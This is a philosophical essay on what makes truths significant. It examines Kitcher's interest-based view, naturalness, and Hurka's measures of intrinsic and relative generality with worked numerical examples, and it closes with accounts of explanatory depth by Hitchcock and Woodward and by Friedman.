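Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) gives the best-known interest-based account of scientific knowledge. Magnus explains in *Regarding scientific significance* (2008) that Kitcher had earlier treated significance as unproblematic but came to think it depends on what a community cares about.

Kitcher compares science to map-making. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, spells out the comparison with three maps. A topographic map shows hills and rivers but is little help in finding your way around a city. An underground railway map distorts distances and leaves out most of what is on the surface. An electoral map shows little except boundaries and votes. Each is good for its purpose, and Kitcher thinks the idea of an ideal atlas that serves every purpose is absurd. He thinks science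 likewise has no goal independent of context.

To support this, he goes through the goals that philosophers have proposed, such as finding the laws of nature or the fundamental causal processes. He asks of each, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?", and finds no good answer once we set aside practical and religious ones. The most promising goal is objective understanding through explanation. But he argues that explanations are too varied for one systematic store of truths to supply them all, and he doubts that the sciences can be unified. For instance, selection pressure explains a trend in the numbers of boys and girls born much better than the chemistry behind each birth does. We also cannot pick out the significant truths by counting the explanations they figure in, since every truth figures in infinitely many.

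The last argument is weaker than it looks. Treanor pointed out that two books can leave out equally many truths even though one leaves out more truth, and explanation may work the same way. A law and a fact about a grain of sand could each figure in infinitely many explanations, and the law could still explain far more. The map analogy shows that we need purposes to choose among maps, but not that everything on the ground is equally worth knowing about apart from those purposes.

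Kitcher's positive account uses what he calls significance graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from one question, claim or technique to another that inherits significance from it. In a simple example from Magnus, doctors wanted to keep people healthy, so they wanted to know what causes syphilis, so they asked how cases varied with climate and season. Once researchers had found the bacillus, the question about climate lost its arrows and stopped being significant. The graph explains how a tedious measurement can matter, but the significance it passes on looks instrumental. The facts about climate remained true after the discovery, and they lost their significance only because they no longer helped doctors find the cause of syphilis.

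Any intrinsic significance must therefore lie where the arrows start. Some arrows start from practical aims. The rest start from broad questions, such as how living things grow or what the past was like. Kitcher says we describe people who see no point in these questions as lacking "natural curiosity".

Brown thinks that natural curiosity is too weak a basis for the significance of science. Kitcher has little to say about why satisfying it is valuable, except that some people are dull. Someone who values knowing the laws of nature could say the same about anyone who doesn't. I find no good reply on Kitcher's behalf, and this is a serious problem because his case against context-free goals depends on asking what would be so valuable about achieving them. Brown adds that curiosity varies even among scientists. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria admitted that he had little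 enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe. If only physicists are naturally curious about the questions of physics, either physics loses much of its significance or physicists alone decide how much it has.

Drawing on John Dewey, Brown proposes that an inquiry is significant when it addresses a genuine problem, which is a disruption in some practice. Its significance grows with the importance of the practice and the severity of the disruption, so even a slight doubt about vaccine side effects matters a great deal. This makes significance depend on more than a feeling, but someone still has to judge which practices are important. A fault that stopped every mill would disrupt the paperclip maker's practice about as severely as anything could, but the significance of investigating it would still depend on how important that practice is.

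### Naturalness

Philosophers who think that the world fixes significance often appeal to naturalness, the degree to which a concept picks out real similarities rather than an arbitrary grouping. The standard examples use invented concepts such as hydrium, which applies to hydrogen on or before 1 January 2016 and to helium after that date. The gas in a party balloon today is both helium and hydrium. Anyone who knows the date and the definition can infer either fact from the other, so she learns no more from one than from the other. It still seems better to think of the gas as helium, because all helium atoms have two protons, whereas hydrium in 2015 and hydrium today have little in common except the definition.

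Sider holds in *Writing the Book of the World* that there is an objectively correct way to describe the world, and that it requires concepts that "carve nature at the joints". According to Sass, Sider treats describing the world this way as a basic epistemic good, whose value does not derive from truth or anything else. Finocchiaro's *Seek the Joints! Avoid the Gruesome! Fidelity as an Epistemic Value* (2022) explores the same idea under the name "fidelity", a second way for a belief to get things right.

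The disagreement with the interest-based view is clearest when a whole community uses unnatural concepts. Hazlett's *Limning Structure as an Epistemic Goal* quotes Sider's claim that communities with the wrong groupings may reach the truth but "fail badly in their attempt to understand the world". Suppose a community thinks only in terms of hydrium and a companion concept, which covers helium up to the start of 2016 and hydrogen afterwards. Its members can predict as well as we can, although their laws have to mention the date. They wonder only about hydrium and its companion, and they answer every question they ask. On the interest-based view, they have missed nothing. If we think they have missed something, as I suspect most people will, we have some reason to think significance does not depend on interests alone.

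Significance cannot be only a matter of naturalness either. Being an oxygen atom is more natural than being a skyscraper or a city. Yet Sass ranks truths about the distance between two oxygen atoms below truths about the distance from New York to Boston, and even below those about the distance between two skyscrapers on the same avenue. He concludes that significance explains differences in value better than naturalness does.

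These examples count against ranking all truths by naturalness alone. They count less strongly against the claim that a natural belief is better than an otherwise similar unnatural one, such as a belief about helium compared with one about hydrium. They also fit the interest-based view at least as well as Sass's, since the distance between the two cities may matter only because people live in them.

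A more damaging objection is that a truth can be both natural and trivial. Helms points out that "sand" picks out something real, so facts about a patch of sand pass Sider's test. The paperclip maker's inventory would also do well, because temperature and distance are much more natural than hydrium. Naturalness gives us a reason to prefer one description of a furnace to another, but not to prefer the laws of heat to the furnace's temperature at noon. Even the preference for natural concepts has exceptions. *Naturalness is Not an Aim of Belief* argues that our beliefs about what is and is not natural do not aim at naturalness. For example, we could hardly know that hydrium is an arbitrary grouping without using the concept of hydrium.

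One may also ask why naturalness should matter. Shamik Dasgupta imagines "shmatural" properties, which stand to the natural ones as hydrium stands to helium, and a corresponding "shmvalue" in theorizing with them. If we say that people who use shmatural concepts miss something of value, they can say that we miss something of shmvalue. Sider (2022) replies in *Dasgupta's Detonation* that a proper understanding of objectivity meets the challenge. Whether or not he is right, the challenge resembles Kitcher's question about the laws of nature. Every theory of basic value faces something like it, including an interest theory that treats satisfied curiosity as basic, because no further good explains why a basic good is good.

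### Whose interests count?

If a truth's significance depends on someone's interests, we need to specify whose. Kitcher, as Magnus reads him, always ties significance to particular inquirers. If the inquirer's own interests count, the number of paperclips in a warehouse is significant to a mind that cares about paperclips, and we cannot say that this mind has the wrong priorities.

If the count has only instrumental value because the paperclip maker only wants to use it, the same is true of the physics, unless the machine happens to be curious about physics. We can also imagine another mind that simply wonders how many paperclips there are, as a child in a museum wonders about dinosaurs. For that mind, the count would be one of the questions from which Kitcher's arrows start. Anyone who still finds the count trivial must be relying on something other than the inquirer's interests.

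Human interests give a more familiar ranking, since many people are curious about physics and hardly anyone is curious about the temperature of a particular mill. But suppose the paperclip maker has left no humans alive. If a truth is significant only while some human takes an interest in it, no truth is significant once the last human dies. The laws of motion become as insignificant as the facts about the sand, although the laws themselves haven't changed. Kitcher ties his graphs to a time as well as a community, which seems to point towards this result, though he was writing about how a society should organize its research, not about what matters in a world without humans.

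A defender of human interests may reply that we can judge a future without us by our present interests, just as we can judge that it would be bad if animals suffered there. The laws would then remain significant. The reply is coherent, but it implies that the distance from New York to Boston would also remain significant when nobody was left to make the journey, unless we count only the interests that come from puzzlement. The mind that wonders about paperclips could also judge a future without it by its own interests, and neither of us would be mistaken.

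Helms develops another version, on which knowledge is valuable because it helps people live well, but does not accept it. On this view, curiosity is a rough guide to what is worth knowing, as taste is to nutrition. This explains why human interests should count, but it requires giving up the claim that knowledge has intrinsic value.

Some interest theorists appeal instead to idealized curiosity, meaning what a rational and well-informed inquirer would want to know. This deals with the crystal healing case, but it is hard to say how well informed the inquirer should be. Brady notes that too much information would probably eliminate the inquirer's curiosity. Helms adds that with too little, her curiosity may mislead her. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that intelligent aliens exist will be very curious about what they are like, but if there are none, she has nothing to discover.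 Magnus raises a related problem for Kitcher, who imagines citizens deliberating under ideal conditions about which research to pursue. People's curiosity depends on the order in which they hear things, and even on whether a class comes before or after lunch, so the ideal conditions do not yield a definite list of research to pursue.

Idealization also leaves open whose curiosity to idealize. Better information and reasoning would correct the paperclip maker's mistakes about where to find iron, but there is no obvious reason they would make it want to know about the stars for their own sake. If we stipulated that an ideal inquirer wants to know about the stars, we would be assuming that the stars are worth knowing about, which is the circularity Levin found in Pritchard's account of the virtuous inquirer.

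We can't avoid choosing whose interests count by including those of all possible inquirers. For any truth, trivial or deep, there could be a mind that is curious about it and another that is not. So if one interested mind is enough, every truth is significant, and if all of them must be interested, none is. Requiring a majority doesn't help, because there is no clear way to count possible minds.

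On a better version, a truth is significant to the extent that inquirers could use it, whatever their aims. The laws of mechanics would help almost any agent that wanted to change its surroundings, while the distance between two grains of sand would help very few. This version ranks the paperclip maker's physics above most single entries in its inventory without giving human beings any special standing. But wide usefulness is a kind of instrumental value. The laws are useful to so many possible agents largely because they apply to so many things, and a theory of intrinsic significance could appeal to that breadth without mentioning agents.

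## Generality as the measure of significance

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross ranked knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that such knowledge is better the more facts it explains or could explain. His ideal was a system in which we trace facts back to their ultimate grounds, so that we know why they are true and not only that they are. A harbour master who can work out the tides from the Moon's motion is closer to this ideal than a swimmer who has memorized the tide table.

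Hurka developed Ross's remarks into a detailed account of significance in his 1993 book *Perfectionism* and revised it in the second of his Uehiro Lectures at the University of Oxford in March 2024. He thinks Ross conflated two ideas. How many facts a truth could explain depends only on the truth, but a person has a system only when she has actually used truths to explain others. Hurka therefore distinguishes intrinsic generality, which is how much of the world a truth's content covers, from relative generality, which is how many other truths a knower has used it to explain. He thinks that both make a truth more worth knowing and that the second may matter more.

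Both measures assume that the value of a person's knowledge depends on how many truths she knows and how significant each one is, much as a hedonist considers both the number of pleasures and their intensity. Hurka gives even a truth about blades of grass some minimal value, because he rejects a threshold below which truths have no value. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) attributes the general picture to many writers, who take the best knowledge to extend across space, time and objects and to explain much else that the knower knows.

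### How much of the world a truth covers

The laws of motion hold for all objects at all times and places. A law about falling bodies on Earth covers much less, and a truth about the grass on a lawn covers one small place at one time. Hurka ranks these truths in that order of intrinsic generality, and he gives two reasons why generality matters. One is that people can think about the distant past and faraway objects, while other animals think only about what is around them now, so grasping an extended truth exercises an impressive rational power. The other is that knowledge matches a mind to the world, and knowing an extended truth matches the mind to more of it. The idealist philosopher F. H. Bradley, from whom Ross took many of these ideas, asked how much of his world an item of knowledge contained. Bertrand Russell ended *The Problems of Philosophy* with a similar thought, that a mind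 becomes great by contemplating the greatness of the universe.

The second reason is close to Sass's model of significance and leaves a similar question open, which is how to weigh breadth against detail. The law of gravitation covers every body but gives us only one piece of information about each, while a good biography gives us thousands about one person. Both match a lot of the world, and the idea of matching provides no way to compare them.

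The value of intrinsic generality also can't rise in proportion to the number of things a truth covers. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If value rose in proportion, a law covering all of them would be worth about 10<sup>80</sup> times as much as a similar fact about one of them, and would outweigh all the particular facts anyone has ever known. Hurka finds this not credible, and concludes that each addition to a truth's extent must add less value than the one before, and that the total must have an upper bound.

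He gives no formula, but a made-up one shows how a bound works. Suppose a truth about *n* objects gets one unit for being an item of knowledge at all, plus 10 × *n*/(*n* + 1,000) units for its extent. A truth about one object is then worth about 1.01 units, a truth about a thousand is worth 6, and a truth about a million is worth about 10.99. No truth reaches 11, however many objects it covers. The law is worth roughly eleven times as much as the particular fact, which is at least believable.

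This curve creates a new difficulty, however. Hurka says that intrinsic generality favours physics over geology because the principles of physics extend further. But the Earth has far more than a million rocks, so on this curve a law about rocks and a law about all matter get practically the same score. A curve that rose more slowly would preserve the difference, but we would be choosing it to fit a ranking we already accepted, since the idea of covering more of the world does not determine how quickly the value of further coverage should diminish.

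Some truths also cover a great deal but are hardly worth knowing, such as the truth that every grain of sand in the universe is smaller than the Moon. It covers an enormous number of objects, at all times and in all places, so it should have almost as much intrinsic generality as a law of physics. Yet it seems about as trivial as the distance between two grains. Hurka first says that a truth about more things can explain more, then extends this to claim that a truth is better if the state of affairs it describes includes more. The sand example suggests that the extension goes too far. A defender could return to Ross's wording and count the things a truth covers only to the extent that the truth could help explain something about them. The comparison with the Moon would then get almost no credit, because it explains nothing about the sand.

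The same restriction, counting only explanatory coverage, deals with long lists. The paperclip maker could join all the entries in its inventory with "and" to make one truth that covers trillions of parts. That truth would be highly general if all coverage counted, but joining the entries adds no explanatory coverage. Treanor made a similar point about a publisher who prints a whole encyclopedia as one sentence.

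Hurka makes two further suggestions about particular facts. The first is that knowing a fact remote from us, such as an event in ancient Rome or the chemical composition of a distant star, may have something like intrinsic generality, because it takes the mind beyond the here and now. The examples are attractive, but probably for other reasons. If remoteness had much value of its own, the distance between two grains of sand on a planet in another galaxy would be noticeably more worth knowing than the distance between two grains on the nearest beach. The second suggestion is that an extended truth may be better to know when the knower can identify the individuals it covers than when she knows it only as an abstract generalization. This would further limit the value of a law to someone who knows few of its instances. It would also give a little value to the paperclip maker's inventory, since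 a mind that knows each of its furnaces individually can apply the laws of heat to particular things.

### How much a truth has explained

Relative generality depends on what else a person knows and how she has used it. If she has used a law to understand five other truths, her knowledge of the law has more relative generality than if she had used it to understand two. Her knowledge of the number of blades of grass on the lawn has none, since she can't explain anything with it. Hurka supports this measure with versions of the same two reasons. Connecting truths by explanation exercises rational powers that other animals lack, and if explanatory connections are part of reality, it is good to match one's mind to them too.

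Hurka once came across a pond that university biologists were evidently studying. He supposed that they would know how changes in the water's temperature affected one species and then another. This knowledge had little intrinsic generality because it concerned a single pond, but it had a lot of relative generality because the biologists would have used some truths about the pond to explain many other truths. Similarly, a historian may understand how one battle or judicial decision led to a great many later events. Her knowledge of a single battle then explains more than many people's knowledge of a law of physics does.

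These cases show that the two measures differ and make the account more plausible. If only extent mattered, the ecologists would be experts on something trivial, which they are not.

The battle also raises a question about why laws should be special. To explain why high water came at ten past three, the harbour master needs both the law of gravitation and the Moon's position that day. If she explains that day's tides at a thousand harbours, she uses each a thousand times, so for those tides the Moon's position has as much relative generality as the law. The law has more relative generality once she also explains what happens on other days and other planets, and it has far more intrinsic generality. So Hurka's account needs both measures to rank the law above the Moon's position, as expected, at least for someone who has so far explained only one day's tides.

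### Counting the links

Hurka illustrates relative generality with diagrams in which each point is a truth that someone knows, and a line runs down from one truth to another if she has used the first to explain the second. He gives each truth one unit for being known and one more for every other truth it helps her explain.

His first diagram has seven unconnected truths worth one unit each, for a total of seven. The other two diagrams also have seven truths. In the second, one truth explains the other six. Those six are still worth one unit each, but the top truth is worth seven, one for itself and one for each truth it explains, so the total is 13. The third diagram has three levels. The top truth explains two truths in the middle, and each of these explains two at the bottom. The four at the bottom are worth one unit each, and the two in the middle are worth three each. The top truth is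 worth seven, because its value includes a unit for every truth below it, not just for the two in the middle. The total is 17.

Each of the three totals is *n* + *E*, where *n* is the number of truths and *E* is the number of pairs in which one truth explains the other. The extra value, *E*, is an organic unity, because it belongs to the truths together and would disappear if a different person knew each one.

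Under this rule, the seven truths score highest when they form a single chain, a consequence that Hurka does not discuss. In such a chain, each truth explains all those below it. The first explains six others, the second explains five, and so on down to the last, which explains none. That makes 21 explanatory pairs, so the chain scores 7 + 21 = 28. No arrangement can score higher, because seven truths form only 21 pairs and two truths cannot explain each other.

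| Arrangement of seven truths | Direct links | Indirect links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| One explains six | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Three-level tree | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Single chain | 6 | 15 | 28 |

In an old rhyme, the loss of a nail leads in turn to the loss of a shoe, a horse, a rider, a message, a battle and a kingdom. Someone who knows these seven facts and how each led to the next scores 28. Someone who uses the law of gravitation to explain the tides, the fall of an apple, the orbits of the Moon and the planets, the return of a comet and the flattening of the Earth at the poles scores 13. The gap widens as the number of facts grows. Knowing how a thousand dominoes knock one another over in a line scores 500,500, while knowing one law and 999 facts that it separately explains scores only 1,999.

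This would presumably not trouble Hurka, who calls his scoring the most simple-minded way to assign numbers and says he attaches no significance to it. He could also answer that gravitation scores higher on intrinsic generality. That is fair, but it does not show that relative generality itself ranks the two cases properly, and we can ask whether a small change to the scoring would fix this.

The obvious change is to count only direct links, so that the domino at the front of the line gets credit for the second domino and not for the other 998. But the chain, the three-level tree and the single truth that explains six others each have six direct links, so all three would score 13. Hurka could then no longer conclude that the tree is better than the simpler arrangement, which he introduced the third diagram to show.

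Another change is to give indirect links less credit, for example by halving it with each extra step. The tree would then score 15 and the chain about 17. The chain would score higher under any discount that left some credit for indirect links, because it has more of them than the tree at every distance. The result therefore comes from measuring understanding by the amount of explaining a person has done, not from Hurka's particular numbers.

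Some chains deserve a high score. A physicist may explain the colour of the sky by the way air scatters light, the scattering by the way light moves charges in molecules, and that by the basic laws of electromagnetism. Each step takes her closer to what Ross called the ultimate ground. This chain can have the same shape and number of links as the rhyme about the nail, and so the same score, but it seems far more illuminating. The problem is that chains with the same score can differ so much in how well they explain. Philosophers of science call this quality explanatory depth, and we can't measure it by counting links.

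Hurka assigns the extra value to the explaining truth, because he finds this most intuitive and Ross did the same. He allows that we could instead assign it to the truths explained, or to the body of knowledge as a whole, without changing any total. But the choice matters a great deal if we want to compare the parts of a body of knowledge. Suppose the paperclip maker has used one law of heat to explain a thousand furnace readings. The total is 2,001 units on any of the three methods. On the first method, the law is worth 1,001 units and each reading is worth one. On the second, the law is worth one and each reading two. So the claim that the law is the most valuable thing in this body of knowledge depends partly on where we assign the extra value, and Hurka supports his choice only by intuition.

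### Variety, precision and error

Hurka refines the measure in several ways. First, it is better to explain varied truths than similar ones. Isaac Newton gave a single explanation for the motion of bodies on Earth and of planets around the Sun, which people had thought were quite separate matters. This was more illuminating than explaining another falling stone would have been. Hurka proposes to group truths into kinds by topic, and to give a truth more relative generality when it explains truths of more kinds. With this refinement, the thousand dominoes lose nearly all of their half a million units, since one domino's fall is much like another's. The rhyme about the nail loses much less, because horseshoes, messages and kingdoms are different topics.

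Second, more precise knowledge is better. One person may know that falling objects on Earth accelerate at between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, while another knows that the figure is 9.8. Hurka suggests that the second person may know more truths, since she also knows that the figure is between 8.5 and 11.5, between 9 and 11, and so on. She can also explain the speeds of particular objects more precisely. Hurka doesn't insist on deriving the value of precision in this way, but he finds it plausible that precision is good in itself.

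Precision is probably not always worth much. The paperclip maker might know the temperature of a furnace to ten decimal places, but the last seven seem to add almost nothing. Precision matters more when it helps to explain something. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and Albert Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the difference. The precise figure was well worth knowing, mainly because a rougher one would have hidden the difference that needed explaining. Much of the value of precision may therefore be the value of explaining more.

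Third, Hurka gives some credit to explanations that turn out to be wrong. Take the three-level tree, which scores 17, and suppose that the top belief is false. If the believer also has no justification for it, the belief is worth nothing, but the six truths below it keep their 10 units. If her evidence supports both the belief and her view that it explains the rest, Hurka sets its value, for illustration, at half that of knowledge. The top belief then gets half a unit for itself and half a unit for each of the six truths she takes it to explain, which makes 3.5 units instead of 7. The whole tree scores 13.5.

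If the beliefs below are also justified but false, each link is worth a half of a half, or a quarter. A tree of only justified falsehoods would score 6, slightly less than seven separate items of knowledge, but a chain of seven justified falsehoods would score 8.75, more than the separate items. Hurka again says that the numbers don't matter, but a similar result follows whenever false explanations have any value and long chains have a lot of it. A large enough system of justified falsehoods will then be worth more than the same number of unconnected truths.

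Whether this is acceptable depends on why explanation is good. A person who reasons carefully to a false theory may exercise the same rational powers as someone who reasons carefully to a true one. If all the value came from exercising those powers, it would be hard to see why the false theory should lose half of it. Von Kriegstein (2024) raises a general objection to theories that base the value of knowledge and achievement on the exercise of human capacities. Knowledge and achievement both require success, and these theories are not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. Hurka can appeal to his other reason, that knowledge matches the mind to the world. But then this match must explain most of the difference in value between true and false theories, and the comparison with other animals explains little of it.

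Newton's theory of gravity is an awkward case for the discount. It is the standard example of a great unifying explanation, but it is strictly false, as the orbit of Mercury helped to show. Newton had excellent evidence for it, so on Hurka's numbers it should get about half the value it would have if it were true. That seems too low, because the theory is very nearly right about almost everything to which he applied it. A natural improvement would be to give false beliefs more value the closer they are to the truth. This would help general laws in particular, since a claim about everything can be slightly wrong in many more cases than a claim about one lawn.

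### A law that nobody has used

Suppose a student has memorized the equations of electromagnetism, understands them and has good reason to believe them, but has never used them to explain anything. On Hurka's account, her knowledge has a great deal of intrinsic generality but no relative generality. Knowing a law therefore has some value before she uses it to explain anything, but less than it will have afterward.

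This seems right about the student, but less right about an experienced physicist who learns a new law and sees at once how to apply it to hundreds of things she knows. Although she hasn't yet worked through the explanations, she appears to understand the law much better than the student does. We could account for this by counting the truths a person could readily explain, not only those she has already explained. This would also fit how we ordinarily speak, since we say that someone understands mechanics if she could explain the motion of a playground swing, even if she has never thought about one.

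The proposal has two problems. It is hard to say what counts as "readily", and a good physicist could explain any number of swings, so the count would have no obvious end. Hurka's version avoids the second problem, because nobody has ever given more than a finite number of explanations. But his version appears to make pointless work valuable, since the physicist could keep raising the value of her knowledge by explaining the fall of one pebble after another. To prevent this, Hurka has to say that pebbles are all of one kind and that explaining more of them soon adds almost nothing. But a similar limit could apply to the explanations she could give, so the fact that she has given only finitely many is no longer a strong reason to prefer his version.

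Hurka distinguishes two views of a law's relative generality. On the first, it depends only on what the law helps a person understand now. On the second, it also depends on what the law helped her understand in the past and will help her understand in the future. For achievement, Hurka prefers to count all times, because a single goal that organizes years of work seems better than a series of separate goals. For knowledge, he leans towards counting only the present. It would be odd if a law were more worth knowing today because of explanations the knower has forgotten or not yet thought of.

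On the present-time view, an explanation has to remain in the mind to keep its value. If the paperclip maker uses a law of heat to work out why a furnace has cracked, mends it, and then deletes everything except the furnace's new condition, the law gains relative generality only for as long as the machine retains the explanation. A machine that kept its reasoning would have more valuable knowledge than one that kept only its answers, even if both ran their furnaces equally well. Calculating how far a wire will stretch may not explain anything. If the machine only computes a number and never connects the stretching with its cause, it has used the law to predict and not to understand, and Hurka's measure counts only understanding.

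### Sorting truths into kinds

Hurka needs to sort truths into kinds both for his point about variety and to keep his measure of knowledge finite. He measures a person's knowledge partly by the number of truths she knows, which could be infinite because every truth entails endlessly many others. He answers that we can imagine dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds. Further truths of the same kind would then add either nothing or amounts that shrink quickly towards zero, so the number of kinds a person knows something about would matter most.

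The total value of a set of truths can depend heavily on how they are divided into kinds. Suppose that the first truth of any kind is worth one unit and that each further truth of that kind is worth half as much as the one before. Then each kind is worth less than two units, however many truths it contains. If the paperclip maker's inventory contains a trillion temperatures from a million furnaces, they are worth less than two units in total when they all count as one kind. The same temperatures are worth at least a million units when those of each furnace count as a separate kind.

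Hurka admits that nature does not settle the division, and he says that the sorting is itself a value judgement. He mentions two ideas that might guide it. One is that knowing a greater variety of truths is better. The other is that if the same facts make two propositions true, knowing both is not much better than knowing one.

The test of sameness of facts requires less judgement, and it works well for the problem about infinity. The fact that grass is green makes both "grass is green" and "grass is green or pigs can fly" true, so the second adds nothing. But the test does not help with trivial truths. The distance between one pair of grains of sand is a different fact from the distance between another pair, so a million such distances would count as a million separate pieces of knowledge. To group them as one kind, we need the idea of variety, and we have to judge that these distances are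 too similar for many of them to be worth knowing, whereas the orbits of the planets, say, are not.

This makes Hurka's account partly circular, though less so than some of its rivals. Sass's open list can fit almost any ranking. Hurka asks for a narrower judgement about how similar two truths are, and we can often agree on that without first deciding how much either is worth. Most people can see that the distances between grains are more alike than the causes of the tides and the causes of a war. When we can't judge similarity without first judging worth, the account doesn't help.

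It can be hard to judge whether truths differ in kind independently of the theory that explains them, as Newton's achievement shows. His theory was illuminating because it explained truths of different kinds. But one good reason to put two truths in the same kind is that they have the same explanation, and Newton showed that the fall of an apple and the orbit of the Moon do. If we sort truths this way, his theory turns two kinds into one and so removes the variety that was supposed to make it illuminating. We might instead sort truths by how different they seemed before the theory, and Hurka does speak of realms that people had previously thought distinct. But then a child who learns from the beginning that apples and moons obey the same law would gain less from the law than Newton did. The best option may be to sort by features that don't depend on any theory of their causes, such as falling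 to the ground or circling overhead. Philosophers who believe in naturalness could say that these features mark real differences, though we would still have to decide how large a difference makes a new kind.

### Whether the subject matters

Hurka calls his measures formal, meaning that they depend on how far a truth extends and how it relates to other truths, not on whether its subject is noble or base. Intrinsic generality favours physics over geology, but only because the principles of physics cover more. A geologist who has explained a great deal can easily have more relatively general knowledge than a physicist who has explained little. Hurka adds that people can have valuable understanding of things as limited as a friend's personality, car engines or the popular music of the 1960s.

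Aristotle, at least in one place, thought that the best knowledge must be of the best things in the universe, which for him were unchanging divine substances. Hurka replies that this isn't credible for secular knowledge. Pleasure is better than pain and virtue is better than vice, but understanding the nature and causes of pleasure is not in itself better than understanding those of pain, nor is understanding virtue better than understanding vice. This comparison holds explanatory generality fixed, as Joseph Moore (2024) points out in *Event Summary*. If a theory of pain explains more than a theory of pleasure, it is the better one to know.

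The reply is convincing against Aristotle. A doctor who understands how a cancer spreads doesn't have worse knowledge than one who understands how a wound heals. On this view, the low worth of paperclips is no reason to think less of the paperclip maker's understanding of wire.

But Hurka's examples show only that it doesn't matter whether the subject is good or bad. Its importance could still matter, since pleasure and pain are both important, and so are virtue and vice. To test this, we need two bodies of knowledge with the same structure and extent, one about an important subject and one about an unimportant one. Suppose one person understands how a quarrel spread through a village of 300 people, and another understands how a dye spread through 300 pebbles in a tray. Both know the same number of truths, connected in the same way. Many people will probably think the first person's knowledge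 is more worth having.

Some of this preference surely comes from usefulness and curiosity, since people need to know about quarrels and enjoy hearing about them. We can reduce the influence of usefulness by imagining, as with the two doors, that the knower will die within the hour. The preference then seems weaker, but it may not vanish. Hurka could add that facts about people are more varied, so a true account of the quarrel would contain more kinds of truth than any account of the pebbles. That is plausible for real villages and pebbles, which makes a perfectly matched pair hard to find. The case for complete neutrality about subject matter is therefore weaker than the case against Aristotle, though nobody has refuted it.

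Hurka may not be completely neutral. Joseph Moore reports that in his third lecture, Hurka defended the humanities partly by suggesting that there may be special value in self-knowledge, and by extension in explanations that bear on one's relationships, community and species. Knowledge of the village quarrel might qualify, unlike knowledge of the pebbles. On this view, the special value depends on how the subject is related to the knower, rather than on the subject being especially good, as Aristotle's view requires. But the value still depends on more than form, since two people could know the same truth, connected to other truths in the same way, and it would be worth more to the one it is about.

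The suggestion would fill a gap in the account. A person in Nozick's experience machine who understood physics superbly might score higher on both of Hurka's measures than nearly everyone outside it. If we think she still lacks some of the knowledge most worth having, such as whether her friends exist, generality can't be the only thing that makes knowledge significant.

A similar dispute about form has arisen over achievement, which Hurka treats as the practical counterpart of knowledge. *Games and the Good* contains a disagreement between Hurka and John Tasioulas about why it is good to play games. The aim of a game is trivial in itself, such as getting a ball into a hole, and Hurka locates the value in the difficulty of reaching it and in choosing the activity for that difficulty. Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play rather than achievement, and he defends a relational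 conception against Hurka's formal one. A formal view is harder to defend for achievement than for knowledge, because people also carry out intricate plans for evil ends. Hurka allows that an evil goal might cancel the value of achieving it, which would be a partial retreat from the formal view. He has less reason to retreat about knowledge, since carrying out a plan to torture thousands of people adds to the evil in the world, and understanding how someone else carried one out does not.

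## What makes an explanation deep

Counting explanatory links, as Hurka does, cannot explain why the physics of the sky's colour is more illuminating than the rhyme about the nail. Anyone who thinks deep explanations have more intrinsic value therefore needs an account of depth. Philosophers of science have developed several, mostly without asking whether depth has intrinsic value.

### The range of changes an explanation survives

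Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from the idea that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. Suppose a plant's height rises in proportion to the water and fertilizer it gets. A gardener who knows this can work out how tall the plant would have been with more water. The change in watering must be an intervention, meaning it affects height only through the amount of water. Watering with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant would not count. A generalization is explanatory if it would still hold under at least some interventions that alter the outcome, and deeper if it would hold under a wider range of them. The gardener's rule is shallow because it fails if she pours a season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably cover that case.

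One of their examples is that the van der Waals equation is deeper than the ideal gas law. For *n* moles of gas at pressure *P*, volume *V* and absolute temperature *T*, the ideal gas law is

*PV* = *nRT*

where *R* is a constant. The van der Waals equation is

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

where *a* reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another and *b* reflects the space they take up. If 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C fill 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. If we squeeze the gas into a fifth of a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 123 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 67, which is close to the true pressure. The van der Waals equation therefore holds, at least roughly, over a wider range of interventions on the volume.

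An explanation can also become deeper by including something that a shallower one takes for granted. Galileo's law says that a stone dropped near the ground falls *h* = 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. Newton's laws give *h* = (*GM*/2*r*²)*t*², where *G* is a constant and *M* and *r* are the mass and radius of the planet. This formula shows why the number is 4.9 and what it would be elsewhere. A drop that takes one second on Earth would take about two and a half on the Moon. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

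The generality that makes an explanation deep is different from Hurka's intrinsic generality, which is how much of the world a truth covers. Joining Galileo's law to a gas law with "and" gives a truth that covers both stones and gases but explains the fall of a stone no better. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. The rules for the two circuits are equally deep if they hold under the same interventions. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about three degrees above absolute zero everywhere. This fact covers the whole universe, but on their account it is not explanatory at all.

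So a philosopher who judges the value of knowledge by its depth in this sense cannot argue that physics is deep because there are so many atoms. She could still say that breadth and depth both add value, but she would need a separate argument for each.

### Fewer patterns and more conclusions

On another view, we cannot judge how deep an explanation is without looking at the rest of what we know. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, considers how the motion of molecules explains the behaviour of gases. He thinks that if the laws of mechanics yielded only the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, we would have replaced one brute fact with another. But they also yield the rate at which gases diffuse and the amount of heat needed to warm them, so one brute fact replaces three. The same laws yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law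 of falling bodies. Friedman concludes that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation.

This requires a way to count facts, which raises the same difficulty Treanor found in counting truths. We could join Kepler's and Galileo's laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman answers that they still count as two if we could have enough evidence for one without enough for the other. He admits he has nothing very illuminating to say about this kind of independence.

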